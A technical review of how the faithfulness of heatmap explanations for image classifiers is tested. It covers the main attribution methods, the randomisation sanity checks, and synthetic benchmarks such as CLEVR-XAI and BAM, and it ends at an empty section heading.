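# Whether explanations of image classifiers can be trusted: tests on face attributes and synthetic images

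## What a heatmap claims and how its correctness is scored

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cow" and "sheep", and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of numerical weights that training adjusts until the scores fit a large set of labelled images. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network applies, and it is rarely practical to work it out from the weights. Explanation methods try to recover part of that rule. The most common kind, attribution methods, give each pixel or region of one image a number for its contribution to the score of one class. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows these numbers as colours over the image.

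People use heatmaps to check whether a classifier works for the right reasons, for example whether a network that labels faces as smiling relies on the mouth. This check is reliable only if the heatmap itself is correct. Arras, Osman and Samek noted in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) that most of the early tests of heatmaps used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. Two other kinds of images make it clearer what a heatmap should mark. One is synthetic images, which researchers create so that they know which parts matter. The other is photographs of faces labeled for attributes such as smiling, blond hair or eyeglasses, like those in the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. All of these tests depend on what exactly a heatmap means, which differs between methods more than their similar-looking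 pictures suggest.

### How the main methods compute a heatmap

Write $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ for the brightness of one pixel in one colour channel. Arras and colleagues put ten attribution methods into this common notation, with $R_i$ for the relevance of input $i$. The simplest is the plain gradient:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient at a pixel measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This is the score's sensitivity to the pixel, which can differ greatly from the pixel's contribution to the score. Take a toy detector of eyeglasses with one pixel for each lens and the score $f(x) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$, so that one bright lens is enough for the full score. On an image with both lenses, $x = (1, 1)$, the score is at its maximum and a small change in either pixel doesn't affect it. Both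 gradients are therefore zero, although the lenses are the only reason for the score. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value and also gives zero here.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) as a way round this problem. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black picture, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

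$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy detector with a black baseline, both gradients equal 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so each lens receives 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. This property, called completeness, holds in general and is one of several axioms that together single out integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every one of these characterisations fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the uniqueness is weaker than it sounds. The axioms also don't specify the baseline, and the choice matters in practice. When Arras and colleagues applied integrated gradients to rendered scenes, an average of 71% of the relevance fell on the correct object with a baseline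 in the average colour of the training images, and 27% with a black one.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through a series of filters, and its last filter layer produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid of $h \times w$ cells to get a weight for that pattern, adds up the grids with these weights, and keeps only the positive part:

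$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

It then enlarges $H$ to the size of the image. The result is smooth and coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. In a photograph of a face, a square that size can cover most of an eye.

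Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays roughly constant down to the pixels. For example, if a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. LRP has several rules for handling negative contributions. One includes them in the division, which can produce negative relevance, while another counts only positive contributions. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a test result applies only to the rule tested.

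Guided backpropagation, which plays a part in the later disputes, computes the gradient backwards through the network as usual but also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU (a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero). The maps look crisp, but they don't correspond to any simple statement about the score.

Occlusion methods need no access to the network's interior. They hide parts of the image and record what happens to the score. Hiding one region at a time is the obvious procedure, but it fails on the toy detector, because either lens alone keeps the score at 1. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, hides random combinations instead. It cuts the image into patches of similar colour, runs the classifier on many copies with some patches blanked out, and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the score from the list of visible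 patches, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficient of a patch is its relevance. RISE, a method of 2018 by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, covers the image with $N$ random soft-edged masks $m^{(k)}$ and averages them, weighted by the score that each one leaves:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N\,\bar m}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(x \odot m^{(k)}\big)\, m^{(k)}_i$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average mask value and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A RISE value is approximately the average score of the copies in which the pixel is visible. If the masks hide each lens of the toy detector independently half of the time, a lens gets the value 1, and a pixel that has no effect gets 0.75, since at least one lens is visible in three copies out of four. Only the differences within such a map are meaningful, which matters when we add up the relevance inside and outside a region. Both methods also give the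 classifier pictures with holes, unlike anything in its training data, and its scores on them may be erratic.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Developers of the early methods compared their maps largely by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) quotes the inventors of one such method, SmoothGrad, who wrote that they followed earlier work in judging maps qualitatively because no ground truth existed. Grad-CAM was a partial exception, with studies of human users. Judging a map by eye tests its plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and what a person expects the model to use. But a person checking a classifier needs faithfulness, the agreement between the explanation and what the model actually uses.

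A heatmap can be faithful to the model but look wrong to a person when the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label names. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work that found such failures, including a classifier that labelled a green hillside as a herd of sheep. For a network that detects grass, a faithful heatmap marks the grass, which looks like a mistake to someone expecting it to mark the cow. A heatmap that marks the cow would look right but misrepresent what the network used.

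*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, lays out four possible cases. The network may use the cow or the grass, and the map may highlight either one. The map is correct when it highlights what the network uses. A viewer who judges by plausibility draws the correct conclusion in only one case, when the network uses the cow and the map highlights it. The worst case is probably a map that highlights the cow when the network uses the grass, because it increases people's trust in a faulty classifier.

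Photographs usually allow a test of plausibility only. An annotator can outline a cow to produce a mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the animal, but neither the mask nor the photograph shows what the classifier used. Similarly, a network that predicts "blond" may use the eyebrows or skin as well as the hair. If a heatmap highlights those areas, researchers cannot tell from a hair mask alone whether the heatmap is wrong or the network really used them. To test faithfulness with a mask, they need separate evidence that the network relies on the masked region. Synthetic images can provide some of that evidence by construction. In the scenes of Arras and colleagues, geometric shapes lie on a uniform grey floor and the network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, so the floor contains nothing useful for the answer.

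Photographs also introduce confounds, which are properties of the dataset that vary together with the one under test, so a result can be interpreted in two ways. Object position is a typical confound. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method that marks the centre of every picture, regardless of the picture's content or the classifier, does well on some of the standard scores.

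### Four scores against a mask

Four scores recur in the tests. They all compare a heatmap with a mask, but they can't be used to check whether the mask marks the regions a correct heatmap should highlight.

In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its pixel with the highest relevance lies inside the mask. A method's score is its share of hits over many images. Always choosing the centre of the picture is a strong baseline on this score.

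To compute intersection over union (IoU), the tester picks a threshold and keeps the pixels above it. IoU is the number of pixels that are both kept and in the mask, divided by the number that are kept, in the mask, or both. Arras and colleagues object that IoU rewards maps that fill the whole object. If a classifier recognises a smile from one corner of the mouth, a faithful map covers only that corner, so its IoU with the mouth is low.

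They proposed two replacements. Relevance mass is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mask}} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}$$

For a mask of $K$ pixels, relevance rank is the share of the image's $K$ highest-relevance pixels that lie inside the mask.

Suppose a ten-pixel image has a mask of two pixels, with relevance 30 and 10. One pixel outside the mask has relevance 25 and the other seven have 5 each, for a total of 100. The mass is (30 + 10)/100 = 0.4. The two highest pixels are the 30, inside the mask, and the 25, outside it, so the rank is 1/2 = 0.5. If the same ten values were scattered over the image at random, on average a fifth of the relevance and a fifth of the top pixels would land in the mask, because the mask covers a fifth of the image.

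| Score | In the example | Average of a random map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit (1) | 0.2 |
| IoU, threshold at 20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Relevance mass | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Relevance rank | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The map beats chance on every score, but that means little on one image. A random map reaches a rank of 0.5 or better in 17 of 45 cases (38%), so only averages over many images are informative. The chance level also depends on the mask's size. It is 0.3 for a hair mask that fills 30% of a portrait and 0.02 for a mouth mask that fills 2%, so raw scores for different parts of the face are hard to compare.

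The scores react to different faults. If the threshold for IoU drops from 20 to 8, the second mask pixel joins the selection and the score doubles to 0.67, with no change in the heatmap. If the relevance of the stray pixel rises from 25 to 90, the mass falls to 40/165, or 0.24, and the pointing game turns into a miss, while the rank stays at 0.5. In experiments by Arras and colleagues, mass also varied more from image to image than rank did, because a few extreme pixels can dominate mass. A map that puts all its relevance on one of the two mask pixels has a mass of 1, but its rank can be 0.5 because the second-highest pixel is an arbitrary choice among nine zeros. So rank still partly rewards full coverage, which its inventors wanted to avoid.

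Most methods give each pixel three numbers, one per colour channel, and some of the numbers are negative. Mass makes sense only for a single non-negative number per pixel, so before scoring, the tester has to merge the channels and decide whether to count negative relevance as relevance, ignore it, or count it by its size. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging and reported the best one for each method. This treats the methods evenly, but the scores show each method at its best setting, which a user could not have identified without the ground truth.

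### The randomisation checks of 2018 and their revisions

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps without a mask in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains a particular network, it should change when the network does. In the first check, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

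The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. On Inception v3, a network for recognising everyday objects, the map of a bird stayed almost the same after the researchers scrambled all the weights. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no training and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the filter structure. In a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is the same everywhere in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are. Most of all, the finding weakens the case for judging maps by eye, since an edge map of a bird looks like an explanation of "bird".

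After scrambling, the bird remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input. Both methods multiply by the input, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are. However, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when the comparison kept the signs of the values, so whether integrated gradients passes depends on whether the tester takes absolute values first.

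Later work found other ways in which a sound method could fail. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had confounded the original result. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, random and trained networks both respond to the digit, so correct maps for the two will look alike. They built tasks without this overlap. In one, the picture held a digit and sometimes a geometric shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation marked the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed. The evidence is limited to simple tasks and a handful of displayed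 maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 was not a fixed property of the method.

The opposite error, a pass for a poor map, worried Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly when the weights are scrambled, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in an occlusion test that blurs the highest-ranked regions and measures the fall in the score. They offered two reasons. The usual measure of similarity between maps contains the factor

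$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor nearly vanishes. Pure noise thus achieves close to the best possible result, and gradients in deep networks resemble noise. The other reason concerns the scrambling. With random weights in the upper layers only, the lower layers still filter the image as before, and whatever they ignore, such as the surface of a lake, has to remain irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged, even the class scores stay correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, and the check penalises it for doing so. Binder and colleagues accept the check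 as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights matter to a map, and reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. Their own yardstick has limits that they concede, since blurred images are unnatural too.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the procedure in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version scrambles the weights from the image side upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. This narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes seems to account for only a small part of the differences. The other version measures whether the entropy, or disorder, of the map's values rises once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

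These repairs don't change what passing the check can establish. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that, done carefully, it is too weak to separate the existing methods. If a programming error shifted a perfectly faithful heatmap fifty pixels to the left, the map would still change with the weights and labels exactly as the correct one does, so it would pass even though every region it marked was wrong. Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-scrambling check to a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low similarity supports only the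 conclusion that the map depends on the weights.

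## Synthetic and composite images in which the relevant region is known

To tell whether a heatmap marks the wrong place, researchers need to know which region is relevant, and they can control this by building the images themselves. They decide which part of each image determines the label, make the rest uninformative, train a network on the images and measure how much relevance each explanation method assigns to the part that determines the label. This test works only if an accurate network uses that part, and networks sometimes learn to predict the label from other cues that the researchers overlooked.

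### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues built their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, around visual question answering, in which a network receives a picture and a question and picks one of 28 answers. The relevant object depends on the question, so two questions about the same picture can have different correct heatmaps. A method that always marks the centre or the most conspicuous object does badly. Each of the 10,000 pictures contains three to ten randomly placed objects, often partly hidden behind one another.

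The software that renders the scenes also produces the masks. It keeps a list of the objects and renders each scene a second time, with the lights off and a flat colour for each object, to get their exact outlines. Software also writes the questions, each with a small program that computes the answer. For example, to find the material of the tiny cyan sphere, the program filters the list by size, colour and shape, confirms that one object is left, and looks up its material. In each of the benchmark's 39,761 simple questions, the single object found this way is the ground truth.

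Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counts or spatial relations, and their ground truth depends partly on which objects one chooses to include in the mask. If a question asks about objects of the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask covers only the sphere, while the widest covers every object that any step of the program selects. On the narrowest masks, LRP has a relevance mass of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients. The gap is smaller on the widest masks, where LRP scores 0.91 and integrated gradients 0.87.

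The tested network combined a four-layer convolutional network that processed the picture with a second network that processed the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and only correct answers count toward the scores. In one error, the network called a yellow rubber ball brown, and none of the explanation methods assigned noticeable relevance to the ball. Arras and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. Scoring these maps against a mask of the ball would have penalized them even though they were probably right.

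The table gives the average scores for the simple questions. Large targets have more than 1,000 pixels, and the last column counts relevance on any object, whether or not the question concerns it. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods and listed excitation backpropagation, which is LRP with a positive-only rule in every layer, on a separate line. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes the variance. Deconvnet is a relative of guided backpropagation.

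| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
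| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

An average target covers 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, or 2.6%, so every method beats a random map, most of them by a wide margin. But these are scores at each method's best settings. SmoothGrad's mass score would have been at least 0.10 lower with the noise level and number of samples that its inventors recommend. LRP did very poorly when every layer used a rule that allows negative relevance. Samek, one of the paper's authors, is also one of LRP's inventors.

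Part of the score for integrated gradients comes from its grey baseline. The floor is also grey, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is small there and the floor receives little relevance whatever the network does. This explains much of the 0.97 in the last column. The 0.71 on the target is more informative, because an average target makes up only 16% of the total object area in a scene.

This ranking nearly reverses the results of the randomisation checks by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM could pass those checks and still rank last here, but guided backpropagation's failure conflicts with its fairly good score, unless the choice of task caused the failure, as Yona and Greenfeld argued. The ranking also conflicts with a 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues. They removed the pixels that each method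 ranked highest, retrained the network, and found that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Arras and colleagues suspect that tests on altered networks or images stray too far from the prediction that a heatmap is meant to explain.

Network depth may also matter. Sixt and colleagues (2020) found that LRP and guided backpropagation produce maps that hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues saw no sign of this in their 12-layer network, but said it might appear in much deeper ones.

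### Photographs with pasted objects or planted artefacts

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects into pictures of places, producing images closer to photographs than rendered shapes on a bare floor. Their dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and has 1,000 images for each pair. The object is a third to a half the size of the scene and is placed at random. Every object occurs equally often in every scene, so neither helps to predict the other.

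Yang and Kim trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same images, one to classify the object and the other to classify the scene, and then tested which part of the image each relied on. When they removed the objects, the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% and the object network's fell to 9.7%, about chance level. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the object network's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1% and the scene network's fell to 9.8%.

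So the pasted object matters far more to one network than to the other, although nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either. For this reason Yang and Kim scored differences. They rescaled each map to values between 0 and 1, ignored negative relevance, and computed $G(f)$, the average relevance of the object's pixels over the images that network $f$ classifies correctly. The model contrast score is

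$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

and should be large. Grad-CAM had the highest score of all the heatmap methods. It came just behind TCAV, a method that rates the importance of a concept such as "dog" for a whole class and draws no map.

However, the subtraction does not put the methods on a common scale. If one method raises the object's relevance from 0.3 to 0.6 between the two networks and another raises it from 0.03 to 0.06, both have doubled it, but their scores are 0.3 and 0.03. The score probably favours smooth maps like those of Grad-CAM, because after rescaling they have high values over wide areas, while maps made of scattered peaks have a low average everywhere.

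The input dependence rate avoids the problem by comparing each method only with itself. It uses only the scene network and measures the share of images in which a method assigns less relevance to the pasted object than to the same patch of scene without the object. Random regions score about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored best, which makes the case for Grad-CAM stronger than it would be with the contrast score alone.

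In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's scores for all classes almost unchanged. In over 80% of the images, most of the methods, though not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, still gave the region much more relevance with the dog than without it. This is not conclusive evidence of an error, because the dog may hide some of the evidence for "bedroom" and supply an equal amount of its own. A correct map would then mark the dog.

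They also varied how informative the dog was by adding it to every image of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. When six or fewer classes had the dog, removing it from the bamboo forest images lowered accuracy on them by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The relevance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely followed this pattern, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline however many classes had it.

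A network could ignore the dog even when it is informative, because the scene alone is enough to identify the class. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this by making the original photograph useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with one of two chosen at random. They then altered every image that had one of these labels, by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hues, adding pixel noise or stamping it with a watermark, and left the other images unchanged. Only the alteration predicts the label, so an accurate network has to use it.

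The same reasoning applies to weaker interventions. If each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. When $r = 0.5$, this limit is 50%, and the probability that such a network reaches 95% accuracy by luck on 200 test images is below one in $10^{43}$.

The relevant region must also include places where the absence of a feature can identify the label. If one label goes with a watermark at the top edge and the other with a watermark at the bottom edge, a network can recognise the second label by the lack of a watermark at the top, and a heatmap that marks the top edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted both positive and negative relevance anywhere that one of the alterations could have changed the image.

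They trained 100 networks, kept the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy, and tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP assigns each part of an image the average change in the score when that part is added to a random selection of the other parts. In the toy eyeglasses detector, each lens would get 0.5.

In these networks, nearly all the relevance should fall in the region that could be altered, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of its relevance in that region. A random map would have scored 40%, the share of the image that the region covered. Results also differed between types of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and predict the other label when it is absent.

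### Simple shapes with a computed answer key

The keys described so far mark where relevance should fall, or which of two networks should give a region more of it. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth to evaluate image models*, wanted a key that also gives the amount. One of their two datasets contains circles, squares and crosses, up to two of each per image and without overlap. The other contains only circles, in three levels of brightness. Both have 50,000 training images, and a formula computes the label from what each image contains. The simplest version is

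$$y = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3$$

where each $g$ is the number of shapes of one kind, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the three terms stand for circles, squares and crosses, an image with two circles and one square has $y = 0.55 + 0.135 = 0.685$. A network that has learned the formula must give circles about twice the weight of squares, and the key assigns these weights to the positions of the shapes.

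Such a key depends on a choice about what relevance means. A large circle and a small one add the same amount to $y$. A method that divides $y$ by contribution therefore gives both circles the same total, so each pixel of the small circle gets more. If the key gives all circle pixels the same value, that map is scored as partly wrong even though it describes the formula correctly.

To check the key, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover compared it with maps from LIME, which they chose partly because its weaknesses were well known after more than 5,000 citations. They ran LIME on trained networks and also on the formula itself, where there is no doubt about what has been learned, and reported excellent agreement. A 2024 follow-up by members of the group, *Assessing fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, compared 16 methods on datasets of this type. Gradient and backpropagation methods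 beat both the perturbation methods, which include LIME, and the CAM methods (Grad-CAM and its relatives). This result casts doubt on the choice of LIME as the check. LIME may do well on such sparse images, but it is one of the methods the benchmark is supposed to judge, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) places shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, which, unlike a plain background, contain details that compete with the shapes. The six classes are circles, squares and triangles, either filled or hollow, in random colours, positions and sizes. Some shapes are very small, which is difficult for methods that produce coarse maps. The backgrounds come from the same distribution for every class, so they cannot reveal the class, and the test images use backgrounds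 that did not appear in training. Four networks, including one transformer, reached about 99% accuracy.

The key consists of the pixels of the figure. If it leaves out the inside of a hollow circle, it is too narrow, because the background showing through distinguishes a hollow circle from a filled one. A faithful map might mark the inside, and the benchmark would count this as an error. The missing watermark poses the same problem.

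Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes mainly to judge scores that can be computed without knowing the relevant region, the only kind available for ordinary photographs. One popular score, average drop, multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that marks the whole image gets a perfect result because it leaves the image intact. Across ten attribution methods, average drop agreed least with the known regions. Their own score, ARCC, agreed most. It combines a test that removes pixels in order of relevance with measures of how compact and how stable the map is. On FunnyBirds, an older benchmark of artificial birds, the removal test alone did about as well.

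They then proposed RefineCAM as a remedy for coarse CAM maps. It multiplies the detailed but noisy map from an early layer by the maps from deeper ones. On ImageNet photographs, it raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51 in ResNet-18, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 in the transformer. Multiplication leaves only the regions that every layer marks, so the maps become more compact. ARCC rewards compactness directly, so part of the gain comes from how the score is defined.

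### Why the benchmarks disagree

Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI and first among the heatmap methods in BAM. Such disagreement is common. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks in which the correct explanation is known. They found no consensus on the best method, even though integrated gradients and Grad-CAM each appear in eleven of the sixteen. The conflict went largely unnoticed because most of the benchmarks' creators had not analysed the earlier ones.

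The review does find that the benchmarks agree in part, since some methods never come first in any of them, and it takes this as a possible sign that those methods are unreliable. This is weak evidence, because the benchmarks cover 32 methods, and half of these would never come first even if every benchmark had a different winner.

Comparing whole benchmarks cannot show the cause of the disagreement either, because certain design choices occur together. Five of the sixteen let users build a test from their own images, typically by joining pictures of several classes into a grid and measuring how much of the relevance falls on the tiles of one class. All five use real images, fixed positions and no background, while every benchmark with randomly placed objects has a background. If Grad-CAM did well on grids, the real images, the fixed positions or the lack of a background could be responsible,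 so results from within a single benchmark are more useful.

Object size is the cause with the clearest support. When the CLEVR-XAI test is restricted to large targets, the plain gradient's mass score rises from 0.49 to 0.82, overtaking integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation falls from joint fifth place to ninth. Grad-CAM remains last in mass, but its rank score rises from 0.17 to 0.55. Large objects also make the questions easier, so size may not be the only cause.

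Object size matters most for methods with low resolution. The CLEVR-XAI network reduces each 128 × 128 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers about 330 pixels, while a small object has 189 on average. Even a Grad-CAM map confined to the one correct cell would put over 40% of its relevance outside such an object. ResNet-50 ends in a 7 × 7 grid as well, but the objects in BAM extend over several cells. Coarseness cannot fully explain Grad-CAM's mass of 0.09, which is far below what the grid allows. Arras and colleagues point to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over the grid, which dilutes the information about which places mattered. The choice of layer can also change the resolution. For their comparison of scores, Domeniconi and colleagues took the CAM maps from the end of each network's earliest stage, where the grid is much finer than in the last layer.

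The background can favour some methods because of how they compute relevance. On the plain grey floor of CLEVR-XAI, most of the edges that guided backpropagation highlights belong to objects, whereas a photograph has edges everywhere. A black background helps gradient × input even more, along with integrated gradients with a black baseline. If black enters the network as zero, both methods give black pixels zero relevance, whatever the network does. One of the benchmarks in the review, seneca-img, uses black backgrounds, so these methods cannot lose points on it by marking the background.

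The same map can score differently depending on how negative relevance is treated. Suppose a map has the values +4 and −4 inside the mask and +2 outside. If only positive values count, as in BAM, the share inside the mask is 4/6, or 0.67. If absolute values are used, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues, it is 8/10, or 0.8. If the values are squared, which gave LRP and the plain gradient their best mass scores in CLEVR-XAI, it is 32/36, or 0.89.

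A benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues, also in the review, tests whether explanations give relevance the correct sign. A network decides whether circles or squares cover more of the image. When the answer is "circles", the circles should have positive relevance and the squares negative. Grad-CAM and the LRP rule that performed best in CLEVR-XAI produce no negative values, so they cannot mark the squares correctly.

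The network may affect how the methods rank as much as the images do. Domeniconi and colleagues applied ten methods to ImageNet photographs in each of four networks. Before any refinement, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image, came first in the convolutional network VGG-11 with an ARCC score of 0.54 and last in the transformer with 0.07. These scores involve no answer key and vary widely from image to image, but a difference between datasets cannot explain the reversal. The CLEVR-XAI ranking comes from one small question-answering network, the BAM ranking from ResNet-50, and Zhou and colleagues' ranking from ResNet-34, so some of the disagreement among them may come from the networks rather than the images.

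## Checking that the model uses the features the dataset intends

The designer of a synthetic dataset decides which features predict the label, but training determines which of them the network uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a training set of two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other has a disc in the centre and another disc near the lower right edge. Either object is enough to tell the images apart, and the trained network classified both images correctly. When tested on each object separately, the network classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, which is no better than guessing. It had apparently learned to use the edge objects and ignore the central ones.

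Using far more images, as real benchmarks do, doesn't solve the problem. If both cues appear in every image, networks that use only the centre, only the edge, or both can all reach 100% accuracy. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, where many equally accurate models can rely on different information.

A different mask would not help. If the mask covers only the central object, a heatmap that correctly puts all its relevance on the edge object has a relevance mass of 0. If the mask covers both objects, that heatmap has a mass of 1, but so does a wrong heatmap that marks only the central object.

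This problem is easy to miss because "ground truth" has two meanings, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. It can mean the features that determine the label in the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, including any shortcuts. A test of faithfulness needs the second. High accuracy shows that the model uses the features that determine the label only if the designer has ruled out every other cue, as Zhou and colleagues did by randomising the labels of bird photographs. Even then, accuracy doesn't show which parts of a feature the model uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that recognises squares may use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. Several groups have therefore tried to control or measure what the network uses.

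### Comparing a trained network with its intended rule

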